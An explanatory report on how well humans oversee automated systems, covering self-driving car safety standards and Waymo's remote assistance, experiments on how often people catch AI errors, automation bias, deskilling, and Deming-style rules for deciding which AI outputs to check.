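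A reader suggested to Koopman that self-driving cars would be worth accepting if they were much safer than people overall, even if they were worse in a few rare situations. The reader added that most drivers break several traffic rules a day. Koopman answered that nobody will know the overall result at scale for years, and that until then society will compare the cars with people one incident at a time. That forecast seems plausible, but judging the cars this way gives a vivid incident more weight than the crashes that didn't happen. The reader's argument is stronger for injuries than for deaths, because Waymo's advantage on injuries is large and well measured.

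Koopman proposes minimum standards that a car must meet separately, so that a good score on one can't make up for failing another. A court wouldn't excuse running a red light just because the driver seldom crashes. Besides crashing no more than people do, the cars should put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk, obey traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to, drive as defensively as a competent professional, and do nothing for which a person would lose their licence. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) likewise treats negligence and fairness as matters that a comparison of total risk leaves out.

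One item on Koopman's list is that cheap robotaxis could draw people off buses and trains, which are safer, or lead them to take more trips. Waymo answers that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but that isn't quite the right calculation. Each million miles that a Waymo takes over from human drivers prevents about 3.1 injury crashes, and each million miles of new travel adds about 0.67. Crashes would rise only if the cars added more than about 4.6 miles for every mile they replaced. But a Waymo ride that replaces a train journey prevents no crashes by human drivers.

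### What the public and the law ask for

Surveys suggest that the public wants self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with either people or machines driving. From the answers, they estimated that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped that traffic risk would fall to about a hundredth of its present level.

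Being four to five times as safe means reducing risk by 75% to 80%. Waymo's reported record meets that standard for injuries, but nobody yet knows whether it does for deaths. The cars in RAND's early-start scenario, which are 10% safer, would fall far short. Current mileage is too low to demonstrate a hundredfold reduction in deaths.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people set very high standards for self-driving cars partly because they distrust algorithms and think they drive better than average. Someone who thinks they drive better than average has little reason to switch to a car that only beats the average driver. Such surveys also measure opinions about an imagined product. Koopman cites American Automobile Association polling from early 2025 in which most people still feared the technology, well after Waymo had started carrying passengers.

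US recalls depend on whether a vehicle has a specific defect that poses an unreasonable risk, not simply on whether it drives as well as the average person. Koopman illustrates the gap this leaves by imagining a city where every car drives as well as a typical 18-year-old. The roads would be more dangerous, but there would be no particular defect to recall.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a more demanding comparison. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which excludes drunk or distracted drivers, and for the roads to become safer overall. Separately, a car must be able to drive with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

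| Standard | Drives like an average 18-year-old | Rarely crashes but often breaks one traffic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Fails | Passes |
| US recall standard | Probably passes | Fails if the behaviour is dangerous |
| Britain's Act | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Koopman's list | Fails | Fails |

The British "careful and competent" standard is hard to express as a crash rate, because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Waymo has the same problem with the model it uses in some of its tests, an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the hazard. It can simulate how that driver would respond in a particular conflict, but it can't look up how often such a driver crashes. A regulator can therefore apply the British standard much more easily by testing cars one situation at a time.

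### A driver who watches and an agent who answers

People still supervise self-driving cars in two very different ways. In one, a safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. The car carries on unless the driver acts, so the driver has to notice the problem unprompted and within a second or two. IIHS describes a similar job in ordinary cars with partial automation, where monotony tires drivers and many trust the system too much. The job may get harder as the car improves, because the driver has less to do. Of the 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened while a person was supervising, but nobody can tell whether that is a high rate without the mileage for those trips.

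With remote assistance, a car that is unsure stops or slows and sends a question to a person in an office. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. The cars drive four million miles a week. If they average 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 are moving at any moment, and giving each one its own watcher would take 17 times as many people. The agents don't steer. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the car can reject their suggestions. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that some US staff could make a stopped car creep forward at two miles an hour, though Waymo says they have done so only in training.

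An agent who answers a car's questions does not have to watch long, empty stretches of road, but can help only when the car asks. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses. It handles 9,800 correctly, asks for help with 190 and drives past ten without detecting that it should have stopped. Those ten violations would happen even if the agents made no mistakes. If the agents wrongly tell the car to proceed in 5% of the 190 cases, they add nine or ten more violations, which roughly doubles the total.

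The remote agents who help self-driving cars can give them wrong answers. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo in Austin that stopped on the morning of 12 January for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo, and nobody was hurt.

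The car had been right to stop, and the human check introduced the error. This suggests treating the two kinds of error differently. Waiting unnecessarily for a parked bus delays the car by a minute or so, while driving past a loading one could kill a child. A company could keep the car stopped unless two agents separately agree that it may go, at least when children might be nearby. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 in 400 cases, but the errors may well not be independent, since both agents would be looking at the same camera images.

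A March 2026 investigation by Senator Markey's office (2026), which wrote to seven companies, found that practice varies widely between them. The report argues that a car with nobody on board needs much stricter safeguards for remote help than one with a human backup. The Austin case supports this. A safety driver could have braked after the agent's wrong answer, but in an empty car that "No" was the last human decision before the car moved.

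## Whether human checkers catch AI errors

People who correct an AI's output have to notice its errors, usually without any hint about where to look. Researchers measure how often people do this by giving them outputs whose errors the researchers have already identified. In recent experiments, people caught from less than a tenth to more than four-fifths of the errors, depending mostly on the type of error.

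### Catch rates in experiments

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had 2,784 people in the US check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control which ones were wrong. Each person saw ten tables and marked each figure correct or incorrect, with the rules for choosing the right figure on screen.

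Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a similar study with code. They gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. On two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the study's automatic tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research had 12 employees of a large technology company judge answers that an agent had found by browsing the web. Each answer came with one of three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, or a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

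| What people checked | Error or summary | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Figures from company reports | Wrong digit | 82% |
| Figures from company reports | Figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Figures from company reports | Figure that breaks a stated rule | 31% |
| Code | Fault that the tests miss | 39% |
| Web agent's answers | With a flowchart | 39% |
| Web agent's answers | With links to the evidence | 52% |
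| Web agent's answers | With a checklist | 65% |

A checker can catch a wrong digit just by comparing the figure with the source table. It is harder to catch a figure that was copied correctly but breaks one of the task's rules, because it matches the table and so seems correct. For example, the checker has to notice that the figure covers one subsidiary when the task asks for the whole company.

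The 39% for code averages over very different faults. People fixed 8% of the faults on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The web agent's three rates are less reliable, because each comes from just 23 judgments and each summary was paired with different questions.

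Checkers also reject correct answers. In one table, the AI's figure was right, but 79% of people marked it wrong. Recognising that it was right took some knowledge of how companies count emissions from electricity.

These rates all come from experiments with far more errors than most offices see, so they probably overstate how well people check at work. Four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, while a clerk checking the output of a decent invoice reader might see one error in a hundred. But people at work know their suppliers and face the consequences of the mistakes they miss, which may make them better checkers.

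### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is easy to confuse with anchoring, in which people adjust too little from an answer they are shown, whatever its source. A researcher can tell the two apart by showing people the same wrong answer and changing only whether they are told it came from a machine or a person.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece would correct a wrong mark. Each teacher saw an exercise in their own subject, with five answers labelled right or wrong and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, which made the fair mark 8, and the others saw only one, which made it 2. The survey randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI, then asked the teacher to set a mark.

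When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label moved teachers 0.3 points, or 22%, further from the fair mark. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

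A teacher who kept the 5 would have been 3 points out. Even when the mark supposedly came from a colleague, and with everything they needed on the screen, teachers removed only about half of that error. They did somewhat worse when the mark was labelled as AI's. Silicon Canals, which went through the paper's tables, also concludes that the failure is not specific to AI. Some of the remaining error may reflect teachers' own judgment rather than anchoring. Every group saw a 5 before marking the exercise, and a teacher might think that four right answers out of five deserve a 7.

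These teachers rated the AI as less able and less fair than a colleague, but they deferred more to its harsh marks than to a colleague's. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

Beck and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. About 1,200 of their participants had answered questions about AI a week before the task, and the sceptics caught more errors than the enthusiasts. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. The two results are compatible because Beck and colleagues compared sceptics with enthusiasts, while the other study compared the same sort of teacher under two labels. An office choosing between two otherwise equal checkers might reasonably pick the sceptic, but nobody has shown that making an enthusiast more sceptical would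 work as well.

### Checks that can't find the error

People who miss errors are often actively checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in all 71 cases where faulty code passed the tests.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Faulty code passed the tests | 71 |
| The person did some further check | 65 |
| The check looked at a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
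| The person recognised the fault | 30 |
| The person fixed it | 26 |

(Two more people fixed the fault in other ways, for a total of 28.) The biggest drop is between the second and third rows. In 23 cases people did something generic, such as rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

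In five cases people produced the evidence, looked at it and still didn't see the problem. In 79% of the cases where people missed a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager can't find the weak checks by asking the checkers how confident they are.

Participants often accepted the web agent's wrong answers because its approach was sensible. This may be why the flowchart did worst. A flowchart shows whether the plan was reasonable, but a step can go wrong even in a reasonable plan. In an earlier study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Half of those people didn't notice.

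### Rare errors and fading attention

Checkers find it harder to stay alert as errors become rarer. Naito argues from earlier research that they check less and miss a disproportionate share of the few errors that remain. The vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found this effect in visual searches, where people overlook a larger share of the targets when few images contain one. Attention also drifts when a machine does most of the work. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that pilots' minds wander more under automation.

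Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that people's alertness to AI errors can fade quickly. Some tasks had visible faults, which made the tests fail, and these seemed to make people more alert. When a hidden fault came straight after a visible one, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

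Time pressure has a similar effect to inattention. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

### How a more accurate AI can make its checkers worse

If errors are harder to catch when they are rare, improving an AI will tend to lower the catch rate. Suppose the error rate falls from e₁ to e₂, and the catch rate falls from c₁ to c₂ as a result. More errors then escape than before if

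c₂ < 1 − (e₁ ÷ e₂) × (1 − c₁)

In the earlier example of 10,000 invoices, a reviewer who catches 70% of the AI's 200 errors lets 60 through. A new version that halves the error rate to 1% makes 100 errors. If the reviewer now catches less than 40% of them, more errors get through than before, even though the AI is more accurate. At 30%, for example, 70 wrong invoices get through.

This effect has a limit. If the new AI's error rate were below 0.6%, fewer than 60 invoices would be wrong, and the company would be better off even if the reviewer caught none of them. The danger is at intermediate error rates, where the AI is accurate enough that its reviewer becomes less careful but still makes enough errors to need review.

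Reviewers are also badly placed to notice the decline in their own checking, because they see only the errors they catch:

apparent error rate = error rate × catch rate

If the AI makes an error on 1% of invoices, a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors finds about one per 143 invoices. A reviewer who catches only 30% finds about one per 333, and might well conclude that the AI is excellent and needs even less checking.

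The catch rate can fall even when people check as carefully as before. Suppose half of an AI's errors are wrong digits and half are broken rules. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, people would catch about 57% of them. If a new version makes no digit errors but just as many rule errors, equally careful people would catch 31%, yet they would miss fewer errors in total (about 34 for every 43 they missed before). An office whose catch rate falls should find out whether the errors or the people have changed.

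### When people and AI do better together

Whether a person improves an AI's work seems to depend on which of them is better at the job. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

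The person checking usually decides whether to use their own answer or the AI's, so whether checking helps probably depends on which of them is better at the task. Someone better than the AI can generally tell when it is wrong, but someone worse will overrule it when it is right. Margondai and colleagues point out that most experiments on this used simple classifiers from before today's language models. The results also varied enormously.

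In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) found much the same split with language models. In a Yale trial, over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks with one of 13 AI models or without AI, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. Merali also had the models do the analytical and writing tasks on their own.

| | AI alone | Person using the AI |
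|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 3.5 |
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5 to above 6 | about 4.3 |

People did almost equally well with a weak model and a strong one. With either model, they did better than people with no AI. They also did better than the weak model alone, but much worse than the strong model alone.

Merali concludes that participants damaged the strongest models' work, which may be a slight overstatement. Participants had a chatbot to use as they liked, not a finished draft to review, so some may have asked it poor questions or ignored what it wrote. They did have a good reason to submit the best version they could get, since a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. Either way, a company that bought these people a better model would have got the work done faster but no better.

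People can also waste an AI's accuracy by trusting it too little, the opposite of automation bias. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own information. Background information about the patient did improve their performance, which suggests that people can contribute by adding facts the AI doesn't have.

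A newer analysis is more encouraging. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which updates itself as studies appear, covers 420 papers and finds that people with AI do better than people without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. An improvement of that size would move an average worker ahead of about 70% of unaided colleagues. This doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, because it compares the combination with people alone instead of with the better partner. (AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers with minimal human involvement, so anyone who relies on the 0.53 is relying on lightly checked AI output.)

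The gains are clearest when the person and the AI are about equally good and make different mistakes. In Neuse and colleagues' study of medical records, for instance, people who corrected the model's answers were far more accurate than people or the model alone.

The benefit of having a person check AI output depends on what the office would otherwise do. A person working with AI usually does better than a person alone, but does better than the AI alone when the person has more information about the case than the AI.

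### Loss of skill

Checkers may also lose their skills if AI does the work they used to practise on. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after they began using AI regularly in other colonoscopies. The share of these unaided procedures in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the real decline could be minor or severe.

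The drop in detection may not reflect a decline in skill. According to Margondai and colleagues, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and only 19 doctors took part. The study didn't report how long they spent withdrawing the scope, which is when most of the searching happens. The average number of adenomas per procedure also didn't fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse at spotting them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advises caution about blaming AI alone. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring.

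Evidence on how older technology affects people's skills is mixed. Margondai and colleagues report that automation left pilots' ability to fly by hand largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Those are roughly the skills a checker needs. However, two large reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematics. A calculator does only the arithmetic, whereas a language model can also do the reasoning, so pilots may be the better comparison. It is too early to say that checking AI output ruins people's skills. If it does, they could miss many more errors, given that advanced programmers fixed more than three times as many hidden faults as beginners.

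### Remedies that failed

Several obvious remedies did little or nothing when researchers tested them.

Beck and colleagues promised half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but accuracy didn't improve. The bonus was small and few could win it, but money can't help much with errors that people don't know how to recognise. When Merali offered double pay for reaching a certain grade, the average grade was still below that level.

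Seeing errors early also did little to improve people's later checking. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three right ones, and this made no meaningful difference to how they checked the rest. In the coding study, people fixed 39% of the hidden faults that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. Any extra alertness in the next task had disappeared by later tasks.

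Explanations from the AI have often failed to reduce automation bias, according to Naito. They may even do harm by making wrong answers look credible.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features of their three summaries into a new interface and tested it on 12 more people. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either the new interface or the old one. The whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. People did find errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Staff who feel surer with an interface are therefore not necessarily catching more errors with it.

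When Beck and colleagues' participants had to type the correct value for each figure they rejected, they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68% with this extra step and 66% without it. Where a missed error does much more harm than a needless query, as with a large payment, it would make sense to let the checker flag a problem with one click and leave the correction to somebody else.

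### Remedies that show some promise

Telling people what they missed is the most promising remedy so far. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had performed. Participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second. They checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted and produced evidence of the fault in 57% of cases, up from 42%.

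Part of the improvement may come from practice, because all the participants got the feedback and nobody repeated the tasks without it. Suspicion may also have helped. After failing a task that had seemed fine, one participant decided that "there might be a trap" and checked more thoroughly. An office could maintain that suspicion by occasionally planting errors and telling the checkers which ones they missed.

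*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with better joint results when participants got this feedback and worse results when they didn't. A plausible reason is that people can learn which explanations to believe only if they find out which answers were right. However, these comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

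Showing the evidence next to each claim can expose errors that are hard to see in the final output. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who saw an agent's work as a diagram of connected steps recalled more of the main steps than those who saw a chat log. In one task, the agent read a list of existing reviews but didn't use it to filter out the old ones. The finished spreadsheet made this hard to notice, but the diagram showed that the two steps weren't connected. Diagrams don't always help, and the flowchart in the Microsoft study did badly. They probably help more when the agent misses a step than when it carries one out wrongly. The Microsoft checklist caught the most errors but also took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others.

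A checker can also judge the work before seeing the AI's judgment. This should prevent anchoring, since a teacher who had already given the exercise an 8 wouldn't start from the AI's 5. Dissanayake and colleagues mention this among several ways to make people think harder before they accept an AI's answer, but didn't test it. Doing the task from scratch removes most of the time saving, and the checker then has to choose between two answers, which the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did poorly. The method is best suited to quick judgments with serious consequences.

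### How an organisation can measure its own catch rate

An office can't safely borrow a catch rate from somebody else's experiment, because the rate depends on its own errors and its own staff. It can measure the rate by planting errors. Somebody takes outputs known to be right, puts an error into each, and slips them into the checkers' ordinary work. Then

catch rate = planted errors corrected ÷ planted errors

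The estimate needs a fair number of planted errors. If the catch rate is c and the office plants n errors, the 95% margin is about

2 × √(c × (1 − c) ÷ n)

If a reviewer catches 70% of 100 planted errors, the 95% margin of error on that catch rate is about 9 percentage points. With 25 planted errors, it is about 18 points, which is too wide to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. An office that plants only wrong digits might measure a catch rate of 82% and never learn that its staff miss most of the errors that break a rule. It is better to measure each kind separately and weight it by how common it is:

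overall catch rate = sum of (share of real errors of that kind × catch rate for that kind)

Beck and colleagues found that checkers caught 82% of wrong digits and 31% of broken rules. At those rates, if 30% of an AI's errors are wrong digits and 70% are broken rules, checkers would catch about 46% of them (0.3 × 82% + 0.7 × 31%). In a test with equal numbers of each error planted, they would catch about 57%.

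Planting too many errors distorts the result, because frequent errors keep people alert. An AI that gets 1% of invoices wrong makes 100 errors in 10,000. If the office plants another 100 among those invoices, checkers will meet errors twice as often as usual. If it plants 100 among 1,000, they will meet errors 11 times as often and will probably look much better than they are. Spreading the planted errors over more invoices takes longer but gives a more accurate measurement. Alternatively, the office can keep planting errors permanently, so that the higher rate becomes normal and the extra alertness is a benefit. Either way, it needs a list of every planted error so that nobody pays a fake invoice.

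The same exercise should record how many correct outputs the checkers change, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch 100% of the errors.

An office can estimate a reviewer's catch rate without planting errors by having a second person recheck a random sample of approved outputs, slowly and against the original documents. Suppose the reviewer corrected 120 of 10,000 invoices, and a careful recheck of 1,000 approved ones finds eight errors. That implies the reviewer missed about 79 errors across all 9,880 approved invoices and caught roughly 120 out of 199, or 60%. Because this estimate is based on only eight errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 78%.

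Two people can also check the same batch without seeing each other's corrections. If one finds 50 errors, and the other finds 40 of those 50, the second person's catch rate is about 80%. This works only if they miss errors independently. Two people who start from the same AI draft may overlook the same plausible mistakes. Errors that both miss are left out of the calculation, so the method tends to overstate both people's catch rates.

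## Which outputs to check, and how thoroughly

An office that has measured its AI's error rate and its checkers' catch rate can work out whether checking is worth the cost. Factories faced much the same question when deciding whether to test parts from suppliers. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who taught quality control in Japan from 1950, gave them a simple rule that also works for AI output, with some adjustments.

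### Deming's rule

Deming, in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, divides the cost of testing one part by the cost of putting things right later if a bad part gets through:

break-even error rate = cost of one check ÷ cost of one missed error

The factory should test every part if the share of bad parts is above this figure, and none if it is below. Testing a random half never costs less than both testing every part and testing none. Every part is equally likely to be bad, so if testing one part is worth the cost, testing every part is too.

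A television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each, and found one or two bad ones in 10,000. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the production line cost $30, so testing would break even only if 1% of circuits were bad, more than 60 times the actual rate. Testing wasted nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits, almost a tenth of what the set cost to make. At a bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so checking would break even at one error in 2,000 transactions. Staff got about one in 1,000 wrong, so under Deming's rule, the bank should check them all.

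SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) suggests teaching the rule with a pack of cards in which the clubs, a quarter of the pack, count as defects. Players do best by checking every card if a check costs $1 and a missed club costs $10, but by checking none if a check costs $2 and a missed club costs $5.

The rule in this form assumes a steady error rate, so that batches differ only by chance. Checking a sample from a batch then doesn't help predict the errors in the rest of it. If an AI has a 2% chance of getting any invoice wrong, and a clerk finds four errors in the first 50 of the day, each remaining invoice still has a 2% chance of being wrong. Papadakis, an engineer who applied the rule to several factory cases, points out that it depends on continuous monitoring to keep out batches made while something had gone wrong. Deming wanted factories to improve their processes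 until they could stop testing, but in several of Papadakis's cases they never reached that point and had to keep testing everything.

AI error rates can rise suddenly, for instance when a supplier redesigns its invoices or a vendor replaces the model. For deliveries of unpredictable quality, Deming recommends a procedure devised by Joyce Orsini. The factory tests every item if a missed error costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, and none if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, it tests 200 items from each batch and tests the rest only if it finds a bad one. An office could do this with the first batches after a model update. It would be a poor routine for an AI with a stable error rate, because at a 2% error rate a sample of 200 contains at least one error 98% of the time, and the office would check nearly everything whether or not that was worthwhile.

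### Missed errors and the 10,000 invoices

Deming's formula assumes that a test finds every bad part. People who check transactions at a bank find only half to two-thirds of the errors, by Deming's own estimate. A check that catches fewer errors saves less money, so the formula needs the catch rate:

break-even error rate = cost of one check ÷ (catch rate × cost of one escaped error)

In the bank example, if the checkers catch half of the errors, the break-even rate doubles to one in 1,000. Staff make errors at exactly that rate, so checking everything no longer saves money. If the checkers catch two-thirds, checking everything still saves a little. Deming preferred to have two people do critical work separately and let a machine compare the results.

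In the earlier example, an AI gets 200 of 10,000 invoices wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. Suppose each check costs $1 and each escaped error costs $40. Checking every invoice then saves money only if the AI's error rate is above 1 ÷ (0.7 × 40), or about 3.6%. At 2%, the company would lose money by checking them all. If the reviewer also wrongly changes one in every 200 correct invoices, the error rate would have to be above about 4.3%.

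If the company can tell which invoices are more likely to contain errors, it can check those instead of checking all or none. Suppose it flags invoices for signs such as a failed sum or an unfamiliar layout, and the 2,000 flagged invoices contain 160 of the 200 errors.

| Invoices checked | Cost of checking | Escaped errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 200 | $8,000 |
| 2,000 at random | $2,000 | 172 | $8,880 |
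| The 2,000 flagged | $2,000 | 88 | $5,520 |
| All | $10,000 | 60 | $12,400 |

Checking only the flagged invoices costs the least because 8% of them are wrong, well above the break-even rate, compared with 0.5% of the others. Deming observed that a factory could apply the rule batch by batch if every batch arrived with a label stating its error rate, and a flag is a rough version of that label. The flag has to be informative, because checking the same number of invoices at random costs more than checking none.

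The cheapest policy also lets 88 errors through instead of 60. Catching the other 28 would cost another $8,000, or about $286 per error. Whether that is worth spending depends on the $40 figure, which is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. In Deming's factories, a missed defect usually turned up in the final test, where the company could price the repair. Here, a missed error reaches a customer or a supplier. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) wrote that no one could put a dollar value on an unhappy customer and the business lost as a result.

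A manager who doesn't know exactly what an escaped error costs can work out the costs at which the best policy changes. With these flags, checking nothing is cheapest if an escaped error costs less than about $18, checking everything is cheapest if it costs more than about $286, and checking only the flagged invoices is cheapest in between. A manager unsure whether the true figure is $40 or $100 can therefore still be fairly sure which policy to choose. The $286 threshold also applies to single invoices. An unflagged invoice for a payment so large that an error would cost thousands is worth checking, even though it is very likely to be right.

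Flags can miss a whole type of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI flags for mistakes in US food benefit payments and compares two policies. Under one, people review only the flagged cases. Under the other, a combined policy, unflagged cases can still come up for ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, instead of 80%, the number of jurisdictions that reached their target fell to 17 with flags alone and to 25 with the combined policy. Raising the rate to 100% would still leave the types of error the AI can't detect. A weakness of the combined policy is that a flagged case gets no second review if the first reviewer fails to correct it.

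The invoice company should therefore audit the invoices it doesn't review. Carefully checking 300 of them, chosen at random, would cost $300 at the same price per invoice. The audit would find one or two errors if the error rate is still 0.5%, and about 11 if it has risen to the break-even rate. Without an audit, a drop in reported errors can be misleading. Deming knew of a company that reported fewer defects after it got rid of eight in ten of its inspectors, but customers later started sending the products back.

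### Reviewing by stated confidence

An AI can flag answers itself by stating how confident it is in each one. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow worked out how to use such confidence estimates in machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's reject rule, the machine keeps an answer if its chance of being wrong is below a threshold and otherwise hands the case to a person. The threshold is the cost of handing over a case divided by the cost of an error, so Chow's rule is Deming's rule applied to one answer at a time. Given the invoice prices and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors, the company would review every invoice on which the AI is less than 96.4% sure.

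Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), in *BatteryLake*, use this approach to collect details of published battery experiments. They set the threshold by the errors that would remain:

remaining errors = share accepted without review × error rate among those accepted

The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. For the invoices, it gives an error rate of 0.4% (80% × 0.5%), or 40 errors, but 88 get through because the reviewer misses another 48 in the flagged group. Zhu and colleagues set a stricter threshold for critical details, such as a battery's chemistry, than for descriptive ones. They also require the AI to quote the passage that supports each value, and a program rejects any value whose quotation doesn't appear in the source. This catches many invented values without relying on the AI's estimate of its own accuracy.

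For the rule to work, the AI's stated confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 96% confidence are right about 96% of the time. If they are right less often, the threshold is in the wrong place. Confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that reports 98% confidence on every invoice and gets 98% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which invoices to check.

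Researchers measure this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An office can correct poor calibration by counting how often answers at each confidence level are right. If answers marked 99% are right 95% of the time, it can read 99% as 95%. But this correction can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same stated confidence.

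### How much review confidence saves

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work found in financial firms, from copying the terms of a fund to reconciling account balances. Each model did each kind of work under three sets of instructions, and Ahuja ran each of the 72 set-ups three times. The plain instructions only stated the task. The second set also required the model to cite a passage for each answer, state its confidence, and decline if the document gave no answer. The third added a step in which the model reread its output against the source and corrected it.

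Fifty-seven of the 72 set-ups passed a demonstration, which meant getting everything right once on one case. Only 32 met Ahuja's standard for production. It required at least 99% accuracy over all runs, identical output from identical input, citations that existed at least 95% of the time, and a score of at least 0.70 for how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Ahuja skipped criteria that didn't apply, such as stated confidence under the plain instructions. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration, 22 weren't accurate enough. The other three failed only because their answers changed between runs, which a single demonstration can't show.

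A single demonstration can mislead. In the reconciliation task, the model had to say whether a closing balance was right and, if not, by how much it was off. One open-weight model got 32% of the answers right. It seldom got the amount, but it did about as well as a coin toss on the yes-or-no question, so it would often have looked competent in a single trial.

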